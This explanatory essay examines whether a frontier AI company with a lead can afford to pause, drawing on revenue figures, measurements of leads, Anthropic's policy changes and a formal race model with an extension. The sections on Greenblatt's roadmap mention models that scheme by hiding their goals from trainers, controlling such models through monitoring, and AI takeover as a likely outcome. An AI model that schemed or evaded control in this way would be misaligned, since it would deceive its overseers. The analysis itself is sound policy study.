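# Commercial pressures on a leading AI company that wants to pause

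## What a lead is and what pausing means

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies build them, and the best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Many people inside and outside these companies worry that capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to make the models safe. Some of them have proposed a lead-then-slow plan, in which a careful company races until it is ahead of its rivals, then slows its own capability work and uses the time for safety research. The company's lead is the time its rivals would need to catch up. But customers will pay for a better model, so a company with a lead can release its model now and spend the revenue on the next one, which leaves it no spare time for safety research.

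### How a frontier company earns and spends

Businesses provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and more than 1,000 customers were spending at a pace above $1 million a year as of April 2026. InterCapital, in an explainer for investors, described three ways Anthropic sells access to Claude. The largest by revenue is the API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and commit to no minimum. Large customers can also sign fixed-rate contracts that reserve capacity for them, and individuals can subscribe from $20 a month.

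When customers pay by the token, revenue closely follows use. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, cost $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore brings in $1.20, and Anthropic loses that $1.20 as soon as the customer sends the job elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 at the same price. Rolfes, explaining the business to investors in the Morningstar interview, expected payment by use to replace subscriptions, and conceded that outsiders do not know whether the revenue is "durable and recurring".

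The biggest expense is computing. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was 1.72 times that, so about 58 cents of every dollar that came in went to computing, up from 48 cents a quarter earlier. This spending covers both answering customers' requests and training the next model, which companies pay for months before it earns anything, partly with revenue from their current models. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, though it would have shown a profit without about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations. Google and Meta could use advertising income to support an AI division through a weak year, but Anthropic could not, because AI provides "substantially all of our revenue," according to its stock-market prospectus, quoted in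 Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

### Measuring a lead

A lead is the number of months the closest rival would need to match the leader's best model. Nobody can observe this because it lies in the future, so researchers measure past leads. They pick a score and count the days between when the leader first reached it and when a rival did.

Measuring a lead requires a common scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. A seven-point gap is therefore a lead of roughly six months, if the company behind improves at the same rate as the best score.

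By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the top spot from then until June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays in the lead, which matters for a plan that needs months. It counts each model separately, and in eight of the 17 changes in Epoch AI's table, one OpenAI model overtook another. As a company, OpenAI led for three unbroken stretches of six to seven months each between September 2024 and June 2026. Google took the lead twice between them, for less than a month each time.

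Those stretches overstate the lead a pausing company would have, because OpenAI kept releasing new models throughout. The dates and scores in the same table also show how long each leading model stayed ahead before a rival beat it, which is a more useful measure for a company that wants to stop. Rivals took a little over three months to pass o1, about the same to pass GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about four months to pass GPT-5.2 Pro, and less than seven weeks to pass GPT-5.5 Pro. No rival passed OpenAI's o3 for seven months, but Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within a fifth of a point of it in under three. Three or four months looks like a fair guess at how long a leader could have paused before a rival passed it.

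The count of 17 changes is uncertain because Epoch AI treats any increase in score, however small, as a change at the top, and recalculates old scores as new tests come in. In the edition that produced this count, GPT-5.5 Pro stood 0.3 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In a later edition, Fable 5 stood 0.8 points above GPT-5.5 Pro, though neither model had changed. Both differences are far smaller than the margin of error.

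Other measures put the leaders even closer together. Stanford HAI (2026), the university's institute for human-centred AI, looked at a ranking in which people vote between two models' answers. Anthropic led OpenAI there by 22 points in March 2026, which means, under the chess rating formula the ranking uses, that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 times in 100. In November Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top another scorecard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. But the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, pointed out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the top models tie at 62.

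### How far behind the free alternatives are

Some developers publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run the model. These open-weight models matter to a leader because they are cheap and because no agreement between the big companies would remove them from the market.

Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind the best model in the world on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three in an earlier study that ran to October 2025. The test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of resampled comparisons. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.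 The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months at 14 points a year, so the stricter figure seems the better guide. Epoch AI also thinks its method may overrate open models, which tend to do worse on private tests that their developers cannot practise on.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), gives a newer measurement based on a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out a month earlier. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next open release, so the result depends on the date of measurement. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

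The gap is wider in the areas that worry safety researchers most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The gap may also be widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open, could fall up to nine months behind as the United States tightens chip controls and Western companies make it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs.

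All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and a company's best model may not be among them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release. A leader's true lead could therefore be longer than the public one, or shorter if its rivals also have better models they haven't released. The leader knows its own unreleased models but can only guess at its rivals', which makes it hard to decide how long it can pause without losing its lead.

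### What a company can pause

A pause is a deliberate halt or delay of a named activity, and a company can pause one activity while continuing others. When OpenAI paused some model work in August 2026, it and Anthropic were also slowing some releases or giving new models to selected partners first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* observed that neither company was stopping. In the same article, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that slowing down means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. What a company gives up depends a good deal on which activity it pauses.

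The company can delay the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a new base model learns from a very large body of data. This doesn't reduce sales in the current quarter, because customers go on buying the existing models. The company still pays for the chips it had set aside, but it can use many of them for other work, such as serving customers. The main commercial harm comes some quarters later, because everything that would have been built on the new base model is delayed and the company has an older product to sell than it had planned. Models become outdated quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its prospectus came from models less than six months old.

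Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. A company that halts such a run also keeps its current sales, but the loss comes sooner than with a pretraining halt because the run is closer to a finished product. Developers can produce several upgraded models from one base model by adding more of this training. A two-week halt delays the next upgrade by about two weeks.

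A company may also finish a model and then forbid its own staff to use it. This slows the company immediately, because engineers at these companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments. Customers don't notice, and the company loses sales only when later models arrive late. Unless the rule exempts safety researchers, they lose the model too, which is odd when the pause is meant to provide time for safety work.

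A company that withholds a finished model from general release has already paid for the training and loses sales immediately. It may later find that some customers have settled on a rival. The immediate loss is smaller if the company has more demand than chips, because it can keep its machines busy with older models and mainly forgoes the higher price of the new one. Anthropic may have been in that position in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra reported that the company blamed its thinner margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which suggests it was short of chips. Holding back a release does not slow capability work, because the company can keep training the successor with the help of the withheld model.

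The mildest measure is to release the model and hold back only its most dangerous features, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, but only organisations that pass a verification programme can buy Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin describes as the same underlying model with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. The commercial harm is immediate but small. The company loses some sales to buyers who fail the vetting or don't bother with it, and the safeguards irritate some customers by blocking harmless requests. This irritation matters enough that Anthropic advertised about 55% fewer such blocks than in the previous version. The measure does little commercial harm later, but it doesn't give the company any extra time either.

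The pauses that the lead-then-slow plan needs, which slow capability work, barely affect this quarter's sales. They can still be hard for a company, because the people it depends on react before any lost sales appear in its accounts. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that the length of any slowdown would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is for companies to verify internally that their models are aligned, meaning that the models pursue the goals their developers intend.

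A leader that wants to pause faces commercial pressure from four groups. Customers who pay by the token can switch next month to whichever rival has the better model. Suppliers of computing capacity hold contracts that the company signed in expectation of much higher revenue, and it must pay them even if that revenue doesn't come. Investors bought in at a price that assumes fast growth, and can sell their shares or press management when growth looks doubtful. Researchers can leave for a competitor, either because their company has slowed down or because it has refused to slow down.

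## The plan to build a lead and then spend it on safety

A careful AI company that stays out of the race leaves the field to companies that may take fewer precautions. If it races and is level with its rivals, it can't stop for long without falling behind. The lead-then-slow plan is to get far enough ahead that the company can stop for a while and still be ahead when it starts again.

### The argument for getting ahead

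*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes this argument about countries. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive military advantage, and he thought China could be a serious competitor. He wanted the democracies to hold a healthy lead, partly for safety. If China were only weeks behind, an American project that found a dangerous flaw in its newest model would have to choose between fixing the flaw and staying ahead. A longer lead would give it time to fix the flaw and still stay ahead.

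Aschenbrenner thought a government AI project was inevitable, so in his version officials would presumably decide when to slow down. A government project has no shareholders and doesn't lose sales when it delays a model. His point about time applies equally to a private company, but only if the company is free to use that time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027* has two endings. They finished the "race" ending first, then wrote a "slowdown" ending from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. The slowdown ending is weak support for the plan, because *AI 2027* aimed at predictive accuracy and described its scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation". Kokotajlo has since moved away from relying on a single leader. His 2026 proposal, summarised in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would have several companies reach comparable levels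 under a US–China deal, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a similar call for a "verified slowdown".

### When to spend the lead

In October 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published four plans, A to D, for different degrees of willingness to act on the risk. Plans C and D both leave the decision largely to the leading company. In Plan C, its management takes the danger seriously and will spend the lead on safety. In Plan D, the company may go on training more capable systems, and its safety team can't stop it. The company could have the same lead in both cases, but the plans differ in what its management is willing to give up.

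A later roadmap by Greenblatt and a co-author describes what a Plan C company should do, and the *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* restructures it for a wider audience. The roadmap assumes that the company has a lead of one to twelve months and a management "willing to take very costly actions", such as slowing down for several months. It also assumes that even this management leans towards pressing on and accepting a large chance of disaster to improve its odds of winning.

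Under the plan, the company keeps improving its models for some time. In the preparation phase, AI is too weak to be a major threat or to speed up safety research much. The next phase begins when AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. From then on, the company has to worry about scheming, meaning a model that hides its real goals from the people training it. It still keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. Then it stops making them generally more capable and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to be given that work.

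The plan delays the pause because better AI does more safety research per month. If a company paused for three months in the preparation phase, it would get three months of work from its human researchers. The same pause later would also give it the work of thousands of copies of a capable model. Waiting makes sense only if the company can control its models in the meantime, by monitoring them and limiting what they can do. Greenblatt and his co-author accept some risk that control will fail before the pause, in exchange for more time at the end.

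The company can't use its whole lead before handing the research over to AI systems, because those systems also need some time before a rival catches up. With a lead of four months, roughly the estimate from past scores, a company that kept one month in reserve would have three months for very difficult safety work.

The roadmap's advice shifts toward slowing earlier in two situations. A company with a very large lead can pause once before the threshold and again when it gets there. And if China's progress comes mainly from stolen American models and methods, slowing down gives up little of the lead, because the Chinese developers have less to steal and slow down too.

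Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary developer called Magma. Magma should improve its AI "aggressively" until the AI makes research more than about three times faster. It should spend most of its safety resources on preparation, such as improving security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. After that, it might pursue a long coordinated pause, pursue safe automated research, or destroy itself as a competitor.

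Until the pause, a company following the plan behaves much like one that intends never to pause. Both train the best model they can as fast as they can, and both need money to do it. Outsiders can look at how much a company spends on preparation, but they will have trouble telling a Plan C company from a Plan D company until the company has a lead it could use to pause.

Greenblatt and his co-author call an AI takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" even if a company follows the plan, and they expect companies to do something less reasonable in practice. They recommend the plan only as the best use of limited resources.

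### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a lead allows. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

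The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the rival to overtake. Three steps give the limit:

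1. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with probability of about s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to the rival.
2. If the rival stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s × (1 − e) to the rival.
3. The rival stays behind as long as s − D is no greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4. The rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to win, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. With enmity of 1, the same lead allows safety of only 0.2, because a rival that gets nothing from the leader's success will cut its precautions to zero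 if that lets it win. The chance of disaster is 60% in the first case and 80% in the second.

In this model, a bigger lead makes the outcome safer, as the plan requires, but halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Commercial rivalry would probably raise the enmity, e, because a firm has a lot to fear from a rival whose success would take most of its business, and a company that depends on one product would have a higher e than a company with other income.

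The number of teams also matters, because the gap between the best and second-best teams tends to shrink as more join. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, the average chance of disaster is about 73% with two teams and 87% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing about capabilities makes disaster more likely. If the two teams in that example knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each would choose safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 73% to 60%. A team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. This is a problem for the lead-then-slow plan, because a company has to know it is ahead before it can decide to use its lead to slow down. The leader can learn this from public rankings, but its rival can also learn from them how little safety it needs to give up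 to catch up.

The model gives no way to convert D into months, so the 0.2 doesn't correspond to any real lead. It also leaves out nearly everything that makes a company commercial. Nobody earns anything until a single prize at the end, and teams have no customers, no investors and no staff who might leave. A team's lead stays the same size however carefully it works, whereas a real lead can erode. The leader's only reason to skimp on safety is the rival, and since it prefers a working AI to a disaster, it spends its whole lead on safety. A company that could also make money from its lead would have to choose between the two uses, and the model doesn't cover that choice.

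### Anthropic's written rule

One clause in Anthropic's safety policy is the closest any frontier company has come to putting a lead-then-slow plan in writing. The policy used to be stricter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, made in September 2023, "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place or hold the model back.

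Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made the company's promise to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay development and deployment as needed to meet that requirement, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

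This is Plan C in a sentence, but it has many conditions. "Highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The clause doesn't cover weaker models, however dangerous they are in other ways. It also doesn't specify how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic makes that judgement itself. Clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models will also be hard to get.

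A separate clause applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for the model's safety. Anthropic then promises to match them or delay until it can. If a less careful rival is close behind, neither clause obliges Anthropic to delay. The earlier policy would have required it to hold back a model whose safeguards weren't ready, even with such a rival close behind, which is when holding back costs the company most.

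Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, still includes the clause about a significant lead. In an addition from April, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that the clauses don't cover, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The July version also narrowed the capability threshold, so Anthropic wouldn't count it as crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors kept overall progress level.

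### Why Anthropic changed the rule, and what critics said

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the rest didn't, the company argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this hadn't happened yet. The argument is the converse of the lead-then-slow plan, since a company with no lead can't gain time by stopping and so may as well continue. It has some force, but it assumes that the benefit of Anthropic's safety research outweighs the harm of Anthropic speeding up the race, and Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of that.

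Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when it announced the change. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were out before the studies finished. Second, governments had become less interested in regulating AI. Third, some of the stricter safeguards looked impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

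*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out another of Anthropic's reasons. Crossing a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it, which could have misled everyone about the danger. This seems to me the best reason on the list, because it doesn't depend on guesses about what rivals will do. It is also an admission that commercial cost could distort a safety judgement inside a company that had promised to put safety first.

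Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended the change at more length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He acknowledged that people had come to think of the old policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens, and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

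Some commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were dissatisfied. One said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argued that a company hasn't committed to a pause if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another called the change a broken promise that people had based career decisions on. A third was astonished that the discussion had gone on so long without anyone mentioning that senior people at Anthropic stood to become very rich when the company went public.

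Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change a lot, and that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. His earlier writing on such commitments had discussed escape clauses and relied on the commitments leading to regulation. He also thought political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped.

Readers could reasonably have taken the old wording as a promise, as the critics say, but Karnofsky is right that the policy allowed for revision. His point matters more for a company under commercial pressure, because a written rule of this kind can make it embarrassing to back down but can't prevent it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose a change, the board can approve it after consulting a separate oversight trust, and Anthropic only has to publish the new version by the day it takes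 effect.

### What the plan assumes

The plan works only if the leader knows how long its lead is. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team has perfect knowledge in the version of their model that yields D/e. Greenblatt and his co-author say the lead could be anywhere from one to twelve months, and a company that wrongly believed its lead was twelve months could plan a pause several times too long. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it will often not have enough information to tell which clause applies.

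The plan allows for the time a pause takes, but it also depends on the pause not making rivals faster, for example by sending them customers, revenue or researchers. If a rival four months behind worked 25% faster during the pause, it would catch up in 3.2 months. A pause can, however, slow a rival that depends on copying the leader.

The plan depends on staff and computing capacity being useful for safety work once the company moves them. Engineers who make models faster or cheaper may not be good at working out whether a model is deceiving them. Chips are easier to move, since AI systems running on them can do safety research, but according to the roadmap, people may not be able to check that research as fast as the AI produces it. In that case, doubling the computing budget would produce much less than twice as much safety work.

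Finally, the plan requires that nobody whose consent the company needs refuses. That includes management, which Greenblatt and his co-author assume is responsible. They also consider a company that stops improving its models, lets its rivals overtake it and gives them its safety research. They doubt that any company would do this, because "CEOs will by default strongly push to stay ahead of their competitors". Their two stated assumptions for Plan C cover management and the size of the lead, but not investors, suppliers or customers.

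Anthropic goes a little further by acknowledging in its policy that safety work can require sacrifices and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and by protecting employees who report breaches. It doesn't discuss what happens to its revenue, or who might leave, if it delays a model under the clause about a significant lead. On paper, its chief executive and responsible scaling officer can hold a model back on their own authority, but they still need customers to keep buying and the companies that rent them chips to keep the machines running during the delay.

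## Why a commercial lead may be sold, and why it may pay for caution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that commerce makes AI more dangerous but can also make it safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned of "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and said Anthropic had set out to show that a company could "build carefully and succeed commercially". Many of his critics agree with the warning but doubt that Anthropic can avoid such a race.

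### The case that the company will sell its lead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a reply to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) wrote that "the arc of any emerging technology bends toward money." He agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public on the strength of its lead. This argument doesn't require Amodei to be insincere, because a chief executive who wanted to pause would still have strong reasons to sell the lead.

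One reason to sell a lead is that the company can't save it for later. An oil company that stops pumping for a year still has its oil, but an AI company that holds back its best model for the first two months of a four-month lead has only two months left to sell the best model on the market. If being ahead is worth an extra $1 billion a month, waiting cuts what the company earns from its lead from $4 billion to $2 billion. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. In a post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that this had probably cost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Falling prices also make waiting more expensive. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and that Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

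The argument that a lead is perishable is strongest against withholding a finished model. Delaying training doesn't interrupt current sales, so a company can sell part of its lead while it pauses. Selling can also shorten the lead. Two critics of the race with China wrote in Lawfare that AI knowledge is "leaky" because rivals copy and reverse-engineer it quickly, and that racing ahead often speeds them up. They were writing about countries, but companies also copy one another, and they learn more easily from a model they can use.

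A further objection comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who argued that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer would, which economists call the replacement effect. Suppose a company's current model earns $10 billion a year and its next model would earn $14 billion. Releasing the next model gains the company only $4 billion a year, because it loses the $10 billion from the old one, whereas a newcomer would gain the full $14 billion. A company that already earns a lot from its current model therefore has less reason to hurry.

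This works only if the $10 billion is safe. If a rival is about to release something better, the company will lose most of that money whatever it does, and it gains nearly the whole $14 billion by replacing its own product first. Frontier companies are much closer to this position than to a monopolist's. OpenAI's models often took the top score from other OpenAI models, which a company reluctant to replace its own products would avoid. Anthropic doesn't seem to think its position is safe either. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI build the next generation of AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The replacement effect would matter more to a company with a lead of a year or more.

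A company also has reason to sell its lead because outsiders receive most of the benefit of a pause. Economists call effects on people outside a transaction externalities. Suppose a six-week delay would cost a company $2 billion and prevent $20 billion of expected damage, including $1 billion in lawsuits and lost business for the company. The total benefit would be ten times the cost, but a company that considered only its own finances would be spending $2 billion to save $1 billion.

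The mismatch between a company's losses and the harm it causes grows with the size of the disaster, since a company can't lose more than it owns. thezvi remarked that if Anthropic killed everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". David Hsu of the Wharton business school, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety". He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

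Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?* quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as saying that a pause by one company or even one country is "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. If he is right, a company that pauses alone bears the full loss and the world gains little.

The main objection to the externality argument is that a company bears more of the harm from a disaster than its critics allow. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and its results. A serious accident could easily cost it more than six weeks of delay, and its managers and staff would also live through a global disaster. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public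 purpose. Its directors can therefore count the benefit to outsiders when they decide on a pause. But the form doesn't specify how much weight to give that benefit, and the cost of a delay is certain and immediate, while the accident may never happen.

The last reason is that the groups a pause would hurt can obstruct it. The benefit of a pause is spread thinly over billions of people, while the losses are concentrated on a few groups the company can't do without. Customers, chip suppliers, investors and researchers can all withdraw something the company needs. The public would gain most, but it has no contract with the company and nothing to withhold. The groups that lose don't have to organise, because a customer can obstruct a pause simply by sending its work to a rival.

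Amodei has described this pressure himself. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was trying "to keep this 10x revenue curve going". *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes that remark alongside an earlier one, that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company".

Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against one of the four groups, the shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors, so outside shareholders can't vote down a pause. But votes give the founders no control over customers or researchers, and they help only if the people who hold them want to pause. Anthropic has since said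 it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own. That was too pessimistic, though six weeks is a mild test of its willingness to pause.

### Adding the cost of caution to the race model

In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can keep its safety as high as D/e, where D is its lead and e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success. Caution lowers the leader's score in the race but has no other drawback in the model. A real company that slows down may also lose customers, money and staff, and so have less to build with.

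The following extension is not in their paper. Suppose each unit of safety also lowers the leader's capability by k. A leader that chooses safety s then has a lead of only D − ks, and the rival's choice changes:

1. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below s − (D − ks), which equals s(1 + k) − D. Overtaking is worth about that much to it.
2. Staying behind is still worth s(1 − e) to the rival.
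3. The rival stays behind as long as s(1 + k) − D is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/(e + k).

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader could originally maintain safety of 0.4. If k is also 0.5, it can maintain only 0.2. At that level, its lead has shrunk to 0.1, so the rival can win by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which is worth exactly as much to the rival as staying behind. The chance that the leader's AI causes a disaster rises from 60% to 80%. Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 would have the same effect, because enmity and k enter the formula in the same way.

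All four commercial pressures contribute to k, which includes what the rival gains as well as what the leader loses, because only the gap between the companies matters in the model. Customers who leave take away money that would have paid for training and give it to a rival. Contracts for computing make that loss worse, because the company owes the same amount when sales fall and may have to cut research to pay it. If investors value a cautious company less, it has to sell a larger share of itself to raise the same sum. Researchers who leave take their skills to a competitor.

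The formula assumes that customers and staff do not penalise the rival for its own precautions. If they penalised it at the same rate as the leader, the limit would be D/(e(1 + k)), or about 0.27 in this example, so a leader suffers most when it alone is penalised for being careful.

The leader in the extension still spends its entire lead on safety, but gets less safety for it. The extension therefore doesn't describe a company that prefers money to safety. An owner who wanted to take profits would choose less safety than D/(e + k) allows, and nothing in the model would prevent that.

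k can also be negative. If customers and recruits prefer a careful company, precautions add to its lead. With k at −0.25 and the other numbers unchanged, affordable safety rises to 0.8. People who think that a commercial lead supports caution need k to be negative, or at least small.

### The case that sales pay for caution

A company with money of its own can slow down without asking permission. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and easily sold investments at the end of June 2026, and earned more than $1 billion in interest on it in six months. Sacra estimated Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the third quarter at just under $10 billion. At that rate, the cash would have covered those costs for more than three years with no revenue. Costs will rise steeply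 as new contracts begin, so the cash would last considerably less time than that, but still much longer than any pause that a lead of a few months would allow.

Most of this money came from investors, not customers. thezvi noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from them since its founding and still had $131 billion. Its sales mattered because they persuaded investors to put in so much and covered most of the running costs. So the company gained its independence by growing very fast, and a pause would interrupt that growth. But shareholders can't ask for their money back, so a company can use growth to raise a reserve and then slow down.

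Revenue also pays for models to study. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act for long on their own. He wrote in September that studying their alignment then would have been like learning human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". If he's right, safety researchers need frontier models, and a company that trains them can study how problems arise during training as well as the finished model. But he also said that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk, and no company has a lead that long over its American rivals. He was asking for governments and companies to slow down together.

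Supporters of this view also say that caution wins trust, and that trust wins recruits and customers. The evidence is better for recruits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many came because of some responsible practice, though he gave no figures for this, and an employer is not the best judge of why people accepted its offers. Dubach (2026) recalled in *Two Anthropics* that during OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, its board offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger, and he declined both. Dubach took this as a sign that safety was more than a brand to him, and prospective recruits could reasonably do the same.

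Amodei said only that customers "sometimes" respond in a similar way. Dubach thought Anthropic won its contracts with large firms in regulated industries through side-by-side comparisons by the firms' purchasing departments. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted Anthropic to relax its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic had to go to court for an injunction. A limit on use isn't a pause, but in this case a very large customer punished the company for a safety decision.

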